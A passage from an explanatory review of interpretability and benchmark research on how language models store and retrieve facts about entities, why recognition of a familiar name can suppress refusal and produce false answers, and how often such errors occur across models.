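Geva and colleagues looked for such information in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They converted the hidden state at the last token of the name into a score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and took the 50 with the highest scores. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, after removing common words.

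The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above that at the other positions tested. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When a prompt names the entity first, the model gathers these associations before it reaches the words that specify the attribute.

Most of this information comes from the early MLP layers. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last token of the name lowered the share of related words in GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing attention output lowered it by less than 30%. The average of the name's token vectors before the first layer contained much less of this information, with average shares of 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

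However, listing the top words for a name would not show whether the model has a particular fact. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which suggest the region more than the man. In the cases where an attention layer later brought out the correct answer to the prompt, that answer's average rank at the name was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000. The researchers also used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they did not test whether the hidden state looks different when a fact is missing.

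Later work broadly supports this account but suggests that where facts are stored varies between models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) says that models gather information at the last token of the name as part of the "canonical picture" of recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-based models, but reports that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention.

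### The geometry of stored facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how a single vector could hold many attributes and still let a model retrieve just one. In their theoretical construction, each entity's vector is a stack of R blocks, one for each relation:

x = (v₁, v₂, …, v_R)

Each block encodes the answer for its relation as a series of +1s and −1s. When the model receives a relation, a small MLP processes every block v as follows:

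max(v − f, 0) − max(−v − f, 0)

For the requested relation, f is 0 and the result is v. For every other relation, f is at least 2, which is larger than any entry in the block, so the result is zero. The MLP acts as a selector and doesn't need to store facts about any particular entity. With N entities, the vector needs 6R · log₂(N) + 1 numbers.

The researchers then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 entities. The construction would need 1,153 numbers per entity for 16 relations, but the trained models memorised all the facts with 128. A separate linear readout for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly, including for entities it was not fitted on. When the researchers altered a vector to change one attribute, the model's answer for that relation changed and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

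Models with too little space made errors that resemble known-entity errors. With 48 numbers per entity, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the wrong answers were another attribute of the same entity, compared with 0.4% if errors were random. In those cases, the model had found the right entity but selected the wrong attribute. Real models may make this error less often, because all relations in the experiment shared one set of possible answers, whereas a person's occupation is harder to mistake for a birthplace.

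### Reading attributes from real models

Ravfogel and colleagues also probed five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using 4,610 entities and 42 relations. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the name to the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the correct answer. They tested the probe on entities left out of training and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the probe's output. The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token, where first place counts as 1, second as ½, third as ⅓ and so on.

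| Type of entity | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

The hidden state at a name therefore contains much more than how familiar the name is. Some of the success may come from educated guesses, since the relations for people included gender, country of birth and main language, which a name can suggest. The score for people was already 0.44 before the first layer, where no facts had yet been retrieved, so the rise to 0.69 is better evidence of recall than the final score alone.

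Some prompts put relation words before the name, as in "The century in which [name] was born is the". In those cases, the hidden state may have contained an attribute because the model had already processed those words. The probe results are also correlational, so they do not show that the pretrained models use this information when they answer.

A readout that recovers an attribute also may not detect when the model lacks it. The probe always ranks some token first, even when the model has no information about the attribute. To predict errors, a readout would have to give lower scores when the model lacks the fact. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this. They repeated the experiment on a second dataset, T-REx, but kept only facts whose correct first token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes ranked the correct token first for 53 to 55% of these facts, compared with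 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

A model can also know an attribute that a probe fails to read. The researchers trained a small model on the same facts until it gave the correct answer 99.4% of the time, but linear probes recovered only 71% of the attributes from the name's initial vectors and 52% after the model's single layer. A warning based on such a probe would often be a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the layer loses information because the model's task at the name is to predict the next word of the sentence, not the answer.

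The hidden state can also limit what a readout can recover. In a control experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues gave each entity a fixed random vector and trained only the rest of the model. With enough capacity, these models still learned all the facts, but linear readouts from the entity vectors did no better than chance because the facts were stored elsewhere in the model.

Real models may store some facts in a similar way. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention extracted the answer, and in 30% of them in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, they found an attention head whose weights linked part of the name to the answer. If the model adds a fact only when such a head acts, even a perfect readout of the model's state at the name could miss the fact, because it first appears at a later token.

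## What happens inside the model when it answers anyway?

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport but credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues traced both responses through the model's internal activity. They propose that the model declines by default, and that recognising a name can suppress this default even when the model lacks the fact.

### How the researchers traced a response

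Each neuron in a language model tends to take part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Claude's multi-layer perceptrons, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and many respond to a recognisable topic or situation. For a given prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph by calculating how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of other features and the score of the next token. They then grouped features by hand and labelled each group, for example "can't answer".

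The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested its predictions by raising or lowering features in Claude itself. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and therefore cannot explain why the model attends more to one name than to another. The researchers estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases in which it worked.

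### Refusal by default

Claude's guess of "pickleball" for Batkin reflects pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text plausibly. Developers later fine-tune the model to avoid such guesses when it responds as an assistant.

The graph for the first word of Claude's apology about Batkin contains two competing paths. In the weaker path, features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport. In the stronger one, "can't answer" features raise the probability of an apology. These features are active in text where an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. They receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so part of the push towards refusal does not depend on the name.

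"Unknown name" features add to this effect. They receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature that responds to first names in general. This suggests that Claude also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the "can't answer" features were inactive or more weakly active. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppress the "can't answer" features. As a rough formula, which simplifies the paper's account:

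push towards refusal = max(0, default + unknown name − known entity and known answer)

Recognition can reduce this push to zero without supplying any fact. Two interventions in Claude support this. When the researchers raised the "known entity" and "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The intervention removed the refusal but gave Claude no information about Batkin. When they lowered the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

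Raising the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline. This is another failed prediction, because those features should push it towards refusal. The interventions that did work also had to be large compared with the features' original activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such large changes may also have effects that the features never have in normal use.

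### Karpathy and Batson

When asked to name one paper by Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper by other people. It replied that it could not confidently name a specific paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who helped trace these responses. The table compares the four prompts.

| Question | "Known entity" and "known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Response | What an intervention did |
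|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | too little activity to prevent refusal | active | declines | raising the "known" features produced a random sport |
| Jordan's sport | active | inactive or weak | basketball | lowering the "known answer" features sometimes produced words of uncertainty |
| A paper by Batson | "known answer" features inactive | active | declines | raising the "known answer" features produced a false answer |
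| A paper by Karpathy | several active, but more weakly than for Jordan | suppressed | a paper he did not write | lowering the "known" features substantially produced a refusal |

The effects were gradual. In the Batson prompt, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features fell further as the researchers raised the "known answer" features. In the Karpathy prompt, lowering the "known answer" features made the other two groups more active, until Claude declined to answer. So the relatively weak "known answer" activity for Karpathy had been enough to suppress a refusal that the model could still produce.

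Some of the features active in the prompt "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy" had also been active for Jordan's sport. The researchers had labelled some of these shared features "known answer", but here they were active when the answer was wrong. Reading order does not explain the error, because the prompt puts the relation before the name.

Lindsey and colleagues question whether the circuit tracks what the model knows or only estimates, from the name, what the model is likely to know. Both accounts predict the responses about Batkin, Jordan and Batson, because in those cases familiarity and knowledge go together. The accounts differ on Karpathy, where the evidence favours the second. Such an estimate would often be right, since a model that recognises a researcher can usually name some of the person's work.

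However, one false answer does not show that Claude lacked the fact. It might have named one of Karpathy's papers on another attempt or if the question had been worded differently, especially since any of his papers would have been correct.

One traced error does not show how common the mechanism is. The researchers call their case studies existence proofs and say the sample is biased toward what their tools can reveal. Estimating how many known-entity errors arise this way would require tracing a random sample of errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the researchers conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits of this kind.

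### Steering refusals in open models

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in Google's Gemma 2, using the two latents they chose for separating known entities from unknown ones. To strengthen a latent, they added a multiple of its direction d to the hidden state x:

x(new) = x + αd

The researchers added the vector at the final entity token and at the tokens that close the user's message. They scaled it by a multiplier α of 400 to 550, which made it about twice as long as the hidden state. They then asked 100 questions about unknown entities and searched the responses for common refusal phrases.

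Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every time, while strengthening the known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly. In single examples, the first intervention made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, and the second made it invent facts about a nonexistent player, "Wilson Brown". The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is useful evidence because it does not depend on adding an unusually large vector, although the edit removes the direction at every token, not only at names.

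The autoencoders that supplied these latents were trained on the base model, before chat fine-tuning. The latents still affected refusals in the chat model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing recognition mechanism. This fits the account of Claude, in which features for familiar names feed into a refusal mechanism specific to the assistant.

The same latents slightly affected what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know the player…?", the model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity latent pushed the model further towards "yes", and strengthening the unknown-entity latent in prompts about known entities pushed it away from "yes".

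The effects on refusal were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity latent raised refusals, but the known-entity latent did not lower them. Ferrando and colleagues found strong evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can cause refusal, but only weak evidence that a signal of familiarity can prevent it. The second effect matters because Anthropic attributes known-entity errors to recognition suppressing refusal. Brzezinka later changed refusals in both directions by steering a Gemma-4 model, so the weak result may be specific to the latents or models that Ferrando and colleagues tested.

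Stronger steering towards "unknown" did not always produce a clearer refusal. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin without steering. At α values of 200 to 400, it declined or reported finding no information. At 500, which is within the range used in the experiment, it began by calling him a professional soccer player, although he came from a list of basketball players. At 1,100, it linked him to baseball.

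### How recognition affects retrieval

Recognition may do more than suppress refusal. Ferrando and colleagues also examined attention, which the graphs of Claude had treated as fixed. They ran Gemma 2 on a prompt about a known entity, copied parts of its internal state into a run about an unknown one, and measured how much this restored the original answer. Later attention heads moved attributes from the final entity token to the last prompt token, as in the models Geva and colleagues studied.

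Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, attended more to the names of known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the known-entity latent increased attention to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to known ones. The researchers compared the average effect across later heads with the effects of ten random latents, using 100 prompts and much weaker steering than in the refusal experiment.

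| Significant differences from random latents | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known-entity latent increased attention more | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The unknown-entity latent reduced attention more | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the 9-billion-parameter model, the second-best unknown-entity latent succeeded in 9 of 10 comparisons, so the poor result seems to be due more to one latent than to the mechanism.

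The arithmetic of attention explains why this effect is not limited to one relation. An attention head computes a query q from the last prompt token, and a key k and a value v from the final entity token. Leaving out normalisation and adjustments for position:

score = q · k

contribution to the answer = w · v

The weight w rises with the score. Strengthening the known-entity latent adds αd to the hidden state at the name, which changes the score by α q · (Kd), where K is the matrix that turns hidden states into keys. The query q can depend on the relation, so the size of the change can differ between questions. But the added vector αd does not depend on whether the model has stored the requested attribute.

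A larger attention weight then increases everything the head reads from the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the words the layer-18 head promoted most included "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, but also "Niagara". The layer-20 head promoted "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, the layer-18 head promoted "Westfalen", the region, along with "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen". More attention to a name can therefore promote a correct attribute, an attribute of the wrong kind and a false association at the same time.

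This suggests how the small model that recognised Robert Lewandowski but not his titles could give a false title. Recognition would increase attention to his name whether the question was about his sport or his titles. The head would retrieve the answer for his sport, but for his titles it might retrieve only football, Poland and the names of competitions, from which later layers could produce a plausible title.

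This account combines results from different models. Lindsey and colleagues traced a natural error in Claude but did not explain its attention patterns. Ferrando and colleagues changed attention in Gemma and Llama, but they did not trace a natural known-entity error from the name to the false answer. Recognition could suppress refusal and increase retrieval at the same time, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

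### Does the model rely on the signal in ordinary use?

Large interventions can change a model's behaviour through routes it doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the Gemma latents. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the model's abstention rate rose from 33% to 79%.

They then changed the unknown-entity latent at the final entity token alone. Setting it to a high value that still occurs on ordinary prompts raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is beyond any they had observed on ordinary prompts, raised abstention by 12 points, still far below the original 46. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that most of the published effect came from steering the tokens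 after the name.

In another test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often when the entity was unknown. They then set the unknown-entity latent on the known-entity questions to its values from the matched questions, which reproduced only 12% of this gap, or about 3 points. Setting the known-entity latent on the unknown-entity questions to its values from known-entity questions removed 20% of the gap. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

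They also tested whether the known-entity latent helps retrieval. Gemma's accuracy on questions about entities was 11.2 points higher when the prompt used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The hidden state at the name therefore matters for retrieval, but this latent does not explain the advantage of common names.

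A single latent may capture only part of the model's familiarity signal, so Che and Li repeated the exchange with a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities.

| Share of the gap in abstention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| reproduced by making known entities look unknown | 27% | 89% |
| removed by making unknown entities look known | 61% | 7% |

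The bottom row is more relevant to known-entity errors because it tests whether apparent familiarity suppresses refusal. Apparent familiarity reduced refusal by about 17 points in Gemma but only about 3 points in Llama. The Llama result agrees with the earlier finding that the known-entity latent did not lower Llama's refusals. Other parts of the model may compensate when researchers change a single token, so a small effect does not rule out a larger role. Even so, Claude's circuit may not exist in the same form in every model.

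Other replications have had mixed results. Che and Li cite an experiment on Qwen in which strengthening a single feature did not improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), while removing several features increased hallucination. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, strengthening an unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B by up to 50 times changed no refusals. That latent comes from layer 22, while the one Ferrando and colleagues used comes from layer 15, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

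The same paper reports that the direction separating real from fake entities is almost perpendicular to the direction that produces refusals. The cosine between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. This consistency is less informative than it looks, because both directions were built from short, overlapping lists of words that typically begin a response. "I" and "The" appear on the same side in both, and "It" on opposite sides. If the vectors for all these words were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. A real-versus-fake direction built from hidden states avoids this overlap, and its cosine with the refusal direction in Gemma was −0.06. Models with similar cosines also behaved differently. Gemma 2 2B invented answers to about 70% of questions about fake entities, while Llama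 3.2 1B declined all of them in a small test.

A study of ten open models describes a different sequence from refusal by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured at the last prompt token how strongly a model favours answering:

margin = highest score of a word that begins an answer − highest score of a word that begins a refusal

They then split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. Support for answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined to answer. The components that favour refusal lowered the margin sharply only after that, and they often failed to bring it below zero. On average, the models still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

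This is compatible with a default refusal in Claude, because a default is what happens when no recognised name suppresses it, regardless of which layers act first. But the failure is different. In Claude, recognition suppressed a refusal mechanism that could otherwise have produced a correct response, whereas in these models the push towards refusal came late and was too weak.

The components' labels can also be misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the ones they call "commitment-promoting", responses switched from declining to answering much more often (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%), the reverse of what the name suggests. They explain that these components mainly help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Their tests used questions with no definite answer or with necessary information missing from the supplied text. The tests did not cover wrong answers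 to answerable questions, so whether errors about known entities follow the same sequence remains untested.

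## Which facts are missing for well-known names?

A model can give a false answer about a name it recognises for three reasons. The fact may never have appeared in its training text, it may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, or the model may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. Any of these could explain Claude's false answer about Karpathy's paper.

| Why the fact is missing | Training documents that contain both the name and the answer | Can another prompt bring out the answer? |
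|---|---|---|
| It never appeared | none | only by a guess |
| It appeared too rarely | a few | only by a guess |
| The model did not retrieve it | enough for the model to learn it | yes |

A different question or extra context may bring out a fact that a model has learned but failed to retrieve. However, the model's answers cannot show whether a fact never appeared in the training text or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. To find out, a researcher has to search the training text, which many developers do not publish. Facts about famous people can be absent for ordinary reasons. A footballer may change clubs after the developer collects the text, or nobody may have published the name of his first coach.

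### Counting names and counting answers

Suppose a model's training text mentions Robert Lewandowski in 100,000 documents. Of these, 5,000 also mention Warsaw, his birthplace, and only three also mention the club for which he made his league debut. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a model can see a name often and still have few chances to learn a particular fact about the person. Questions about his birthplace and his debut club have the same name count but differ in how many documents contain both the name and the answer.

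In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They searched five text collections totalling 2.1 terabytes, using a program that matches mentions in a text to database entries, so that different names for Dante count as the same person.

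Accuracy rose steeply with this count. On TriviaQA, the open 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count only roughly measures how often the fact appears in the text. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

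The number of documents that mention the name also correlated with accuracy, but this correlation disappeared among questions whose name and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents. Kandpal and colleagues explain that common names tend to occur more often alongside other names, including the right answers. These questions are the closest their study comes to known-entity errors, because some of them combine a common name with a rare fact. However, mistakes by the matching program matter most when counts are this small, and they could hide a weak correlation.

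Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again with some documents deleted from its training text. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of matching-document counts and removed every document that contained both the name and the answer, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few.

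The deletion came close to creating well-known names with missing facts, because documents that mentioned a name without the answer could stay. But the researchers did not measure whether the second model still recognised the names. They also discarded questions with no matching documents, because they thought a count of zero probably meant a matching error, so their main results concern rare facts rather than facts that never appeared.

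### Popularity matters more for some relations

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as an easier way to estimate how often people write about an entity. They built PopQA, the question set that Gottesman and Geva later used for KEEN. To create the questions, they took facts from Wikidata and inserted the names into templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?" The set has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, and they deliberately included many obscure entities.

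In a test of ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. For its most capable version, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in correctness, so popularity is a useful but limited predictor. Like any score given to a whole entity, page views are also the same for every question about a film, so they cannot predict which of those questions a model will answer correctly.

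The relation made a large difference:

- **Director, author and occupation:** accuracy was relatively low, and in larger models it often depended strongly on popularity.
- **Country and sport:** accuracy was often higher and depended less on popularity. For country, none of the three models examined in detail showed a trend.

Mallen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to guesses based on names and to common default answers, such as "red" for a question about colour. Asking who directed a famous film therefore reveals more about errors on known entities than asking which country the film came from.

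Both studies concluded that larger models would not solve the problem soon. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. Newer results differ from these forecasts, which assumed that later models would improve along the same trend.

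### Newer models have often learned the fact

Calderon and colleagues, whose passage test shows whether a model has stored a fact, compared facts from the most-viewed 20% of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed 20%. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Multiplying these rates gives the following breakdown.

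| Out of 100 facts, Gemini-3-Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| had stored the fact and recalled it | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| had stored the fact but did not recall it | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| showed no sign of having stored it | 0.5 | 5.5 |

For facts from popular pages, retrieval failures outnumber storage failures by about 30 to 1. So when a recent model gives a wrong answer about a well-known subject, it has probably learned the fact, provided the fact is in Wikipedia. Intermediate reasoning raised recall of stored facts by 11.3 percentage points for popular pages and 20.1 points for obscure ones. In thinking-optimised models generally, reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that the passage test classed as not stored, a far smaller share than it recovered of stored facts. That difference supports the distinction between storage and retrieval.

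Small models more often fail because they never stored the fact. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. In larger models, more of the failures involved facts they had stored but could not recall, even with reasoning. The false titles that the smallest Bielik model gave famous athletes may therefore have a different cause from a similar error in Gemini.

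The table somewhat overstates how often models fail to retrieve facts when the question names the entity, because a fact counted as recalled only if the model also answered the reverse questions, which ask for the entity. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the model only had to pick the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so it could often recognise a name it failed to produce. Wording mattered much less than direction. The researchers found no significant effect in 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions.

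The facts tested here are also likely to be in the training text, since Wikipedia is a standard source for it. A famous researcher's minor paper or a large city's obscure statistic may not be in Wikipedia. The older explanation, that the training text mentions a fact too rarely, could still be right for such facts.

### Relations for which a guess comes easily

A missing fact becomes a hallucination only if the model produces an answer anyway. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose that this is easier for some relations than for others because of how the model represents them. A relation is linear, in their sense, if one fixed calculation turns the hidden state of any entity into approximately the hidden state of its answer:

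ô = W s + b

The vector s is the average hidden state over the tokens of the name, taken from a middle layer, and ô is the predicted hidden state of the answer in a late layer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for every entity. This calculation is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. A good map for "country" would take the vector for the Eiffel Tower to one close to the vector for France.

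If the model has such a map from landmarks to countries, it can produce a country even for a landmark it has never encountered, such as "Tedoso Hall", a name that Lu and colleagues made up. There may be no such map from people to their fathers, because the model would have to store each pair separately. With no answer readily available, it may be more likely to decline.

To measure linearity, the researchers took real facts for each relation and fitted W and b on three quarters of them. There were fewer facts than components in a hidden state, so many maps would have fitted perfectly. They chose one with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. On the remaining quarter, they computed the cosine improvement:

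Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here o is the actual hidden state of the answer, so the score measures how much closer the map's prediction is to the answer's direction than the name's own hidden state was. Scores include 0.62 for a company's chief executive, 0.69 for a person's father, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.94 for a landmark's country.

The main experiment uses SyntHal, a test with 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged 5 of the 3,000 prompts as possible matches for a real name. Because the subjects are invented, any specific answer counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such answers among all answers and refusals. The second experiment uses real entities and covers only answers that differ from the recorded one. An AI judge with web search decided whether each was a plausible answer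 of the right type, such as a real country for a question about a country.

| | Correlation of linearity with hallucination rate, invented names | Correlation of linearity with right-type wrong answers, real names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Each correlation compares 15 relations within one model. For invented names, the correlation was 0.90 in a larger Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. So the pattern also appears in larger models, but it does not grow steadily with size.

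The experiment with real names bears more directly on known-entity errors. Across the four models, 81% of 13,960 wrong answers were plausible. One model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera part, which is wrong but plausible because Nike is a company. Another wrong answer gave "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, and the judge did not count it as plausible because no publicly known person has that name. The models were also more accurate on linear relations when they answered. False answers about these relations may therefore be less common but harder to notice.

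That definition of plausibility probably accounts for some of the correlation. A model can easily invent a person's name but will rarely invent a country, so relations with a short list of well-known answers have an advantage. The researchers may also have counted some correct answers as wrong, for example when a person has two occupations. The entities were real, but the researchers did not measure how well each model recognised them, so an unknown share of the errors concerned unfamiliar names.

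The linearity score has a related weakness. If the hidden states of all countries point in similar directions, a map could score well by returning an average country for every landmark. The correlation with hallucination stayed between 0.57 and 0.81 when the researchers replaced the full map with one that adds the same vector to every name. When they tried to control for the variety of answers to each relation, linearity remained a significant predictor for invented names in five of six analyses. The exception was the analysis that controlled only for the effective number of different answers.

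Another test supports their interpretation. The researchers fitted similar maps to predict the first token of the model's answer, and these beat always guessing the most common token by 33 to 37 percentage points, so the maps do carry information about individual entities. But all the evidence is correlational, so it does not show whether that information causes the hallucinations. Lu and colleagues did not alter a model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed, and how often each relation appears in training could influence both linearity and behaviour.

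The prompt affected the number of hallucinations more than any of this. The standard instruction asked for a single short phrase. When the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, hallucinations about invented names fell to zero or nearly zero in most models. A general map might make an answer available, but the model can still reply "I don't know".

### Knowing both facts and choosing the wrong person

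A model can also fail to use a fact that it has just shown it can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description meant to fit both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten.

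The researchers asked the models in separate conversations whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both questions correctly has the information it needs to choose Witten. The table gives results for the four models with extended reasoning switched on.

| | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of wrong choices with both separate answers right |
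|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |

DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist 37.2% of the time without reasoning, and Claude did so 23.9% at its low reasoning setting. More reasoning helped these two considerably but barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions. In every setting, at most 5.5% of the errors were cases where the model had both separate answers wrong.

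Luck probably explains few of the cases in which a model answered both of the separate yes-or-no questions correctly. The correct answer is always yes to one question and no to the other, so a model guessing blindly would get both wrong as often as both right. DeepSeek without reasoning got both right 1,741 times and both wrong only 51 times. It could still have made educated guesses, and one answer to each question is weaker evidence of knowledge than the repeated tests that Calderon and colleagues used.

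Supplying profiles of both scientists almost eliminated the errors. There were none in six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the facts. They seem to have trouble retrieving the decisive fact when the question does not ask for it directly. They also made more errors when they were missing the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than when they were missing the one about the right scientist. The questions could still explain some of the errors, since a description that broadly fits both scientists may fit the wrong one better in some detail.

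Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association from the training text, such as one between a scientist and an award, overrides the decisive fact. They support this with a mathematical model in which the more frequent association determines the answer. But the mathematical model assumes that once the question has presented the two candidates, the rest of its text does not change their relative weight, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also had no access to the training text of the language models they tested, so they could not check whether the frequencies differed as their explanation requires.

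Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which does not fit the simpler explanation that models favour the more famous name. The researchers ranked the scientists' fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia pages, and the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the rest.

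Signals from inside a model predicted these errors poorly. Hu and colleagues tested three methods that read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to detect a wrong choice, and got AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. On questions where the model had both facts, the highest AUROC was 0.73.

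## How common are errors about entities the model recognises?

The error rate for recognised entities depends heavily on the model and on what the question asks for. When the Polish Bielik models describe famous athletes in one sentence, roughly half of the smallest model's answers are unacceptable, compared with about 8% of the largest model's. Gemini-3-Pro, a much larger model, fails on about 16% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages when it answers immediately and on about 5% when it reasons first. These figures only approximate the error rate for recognised entities, because none of the studies both measured recognition and graded many different questions about each entity.

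### Recognition in the Bielik models

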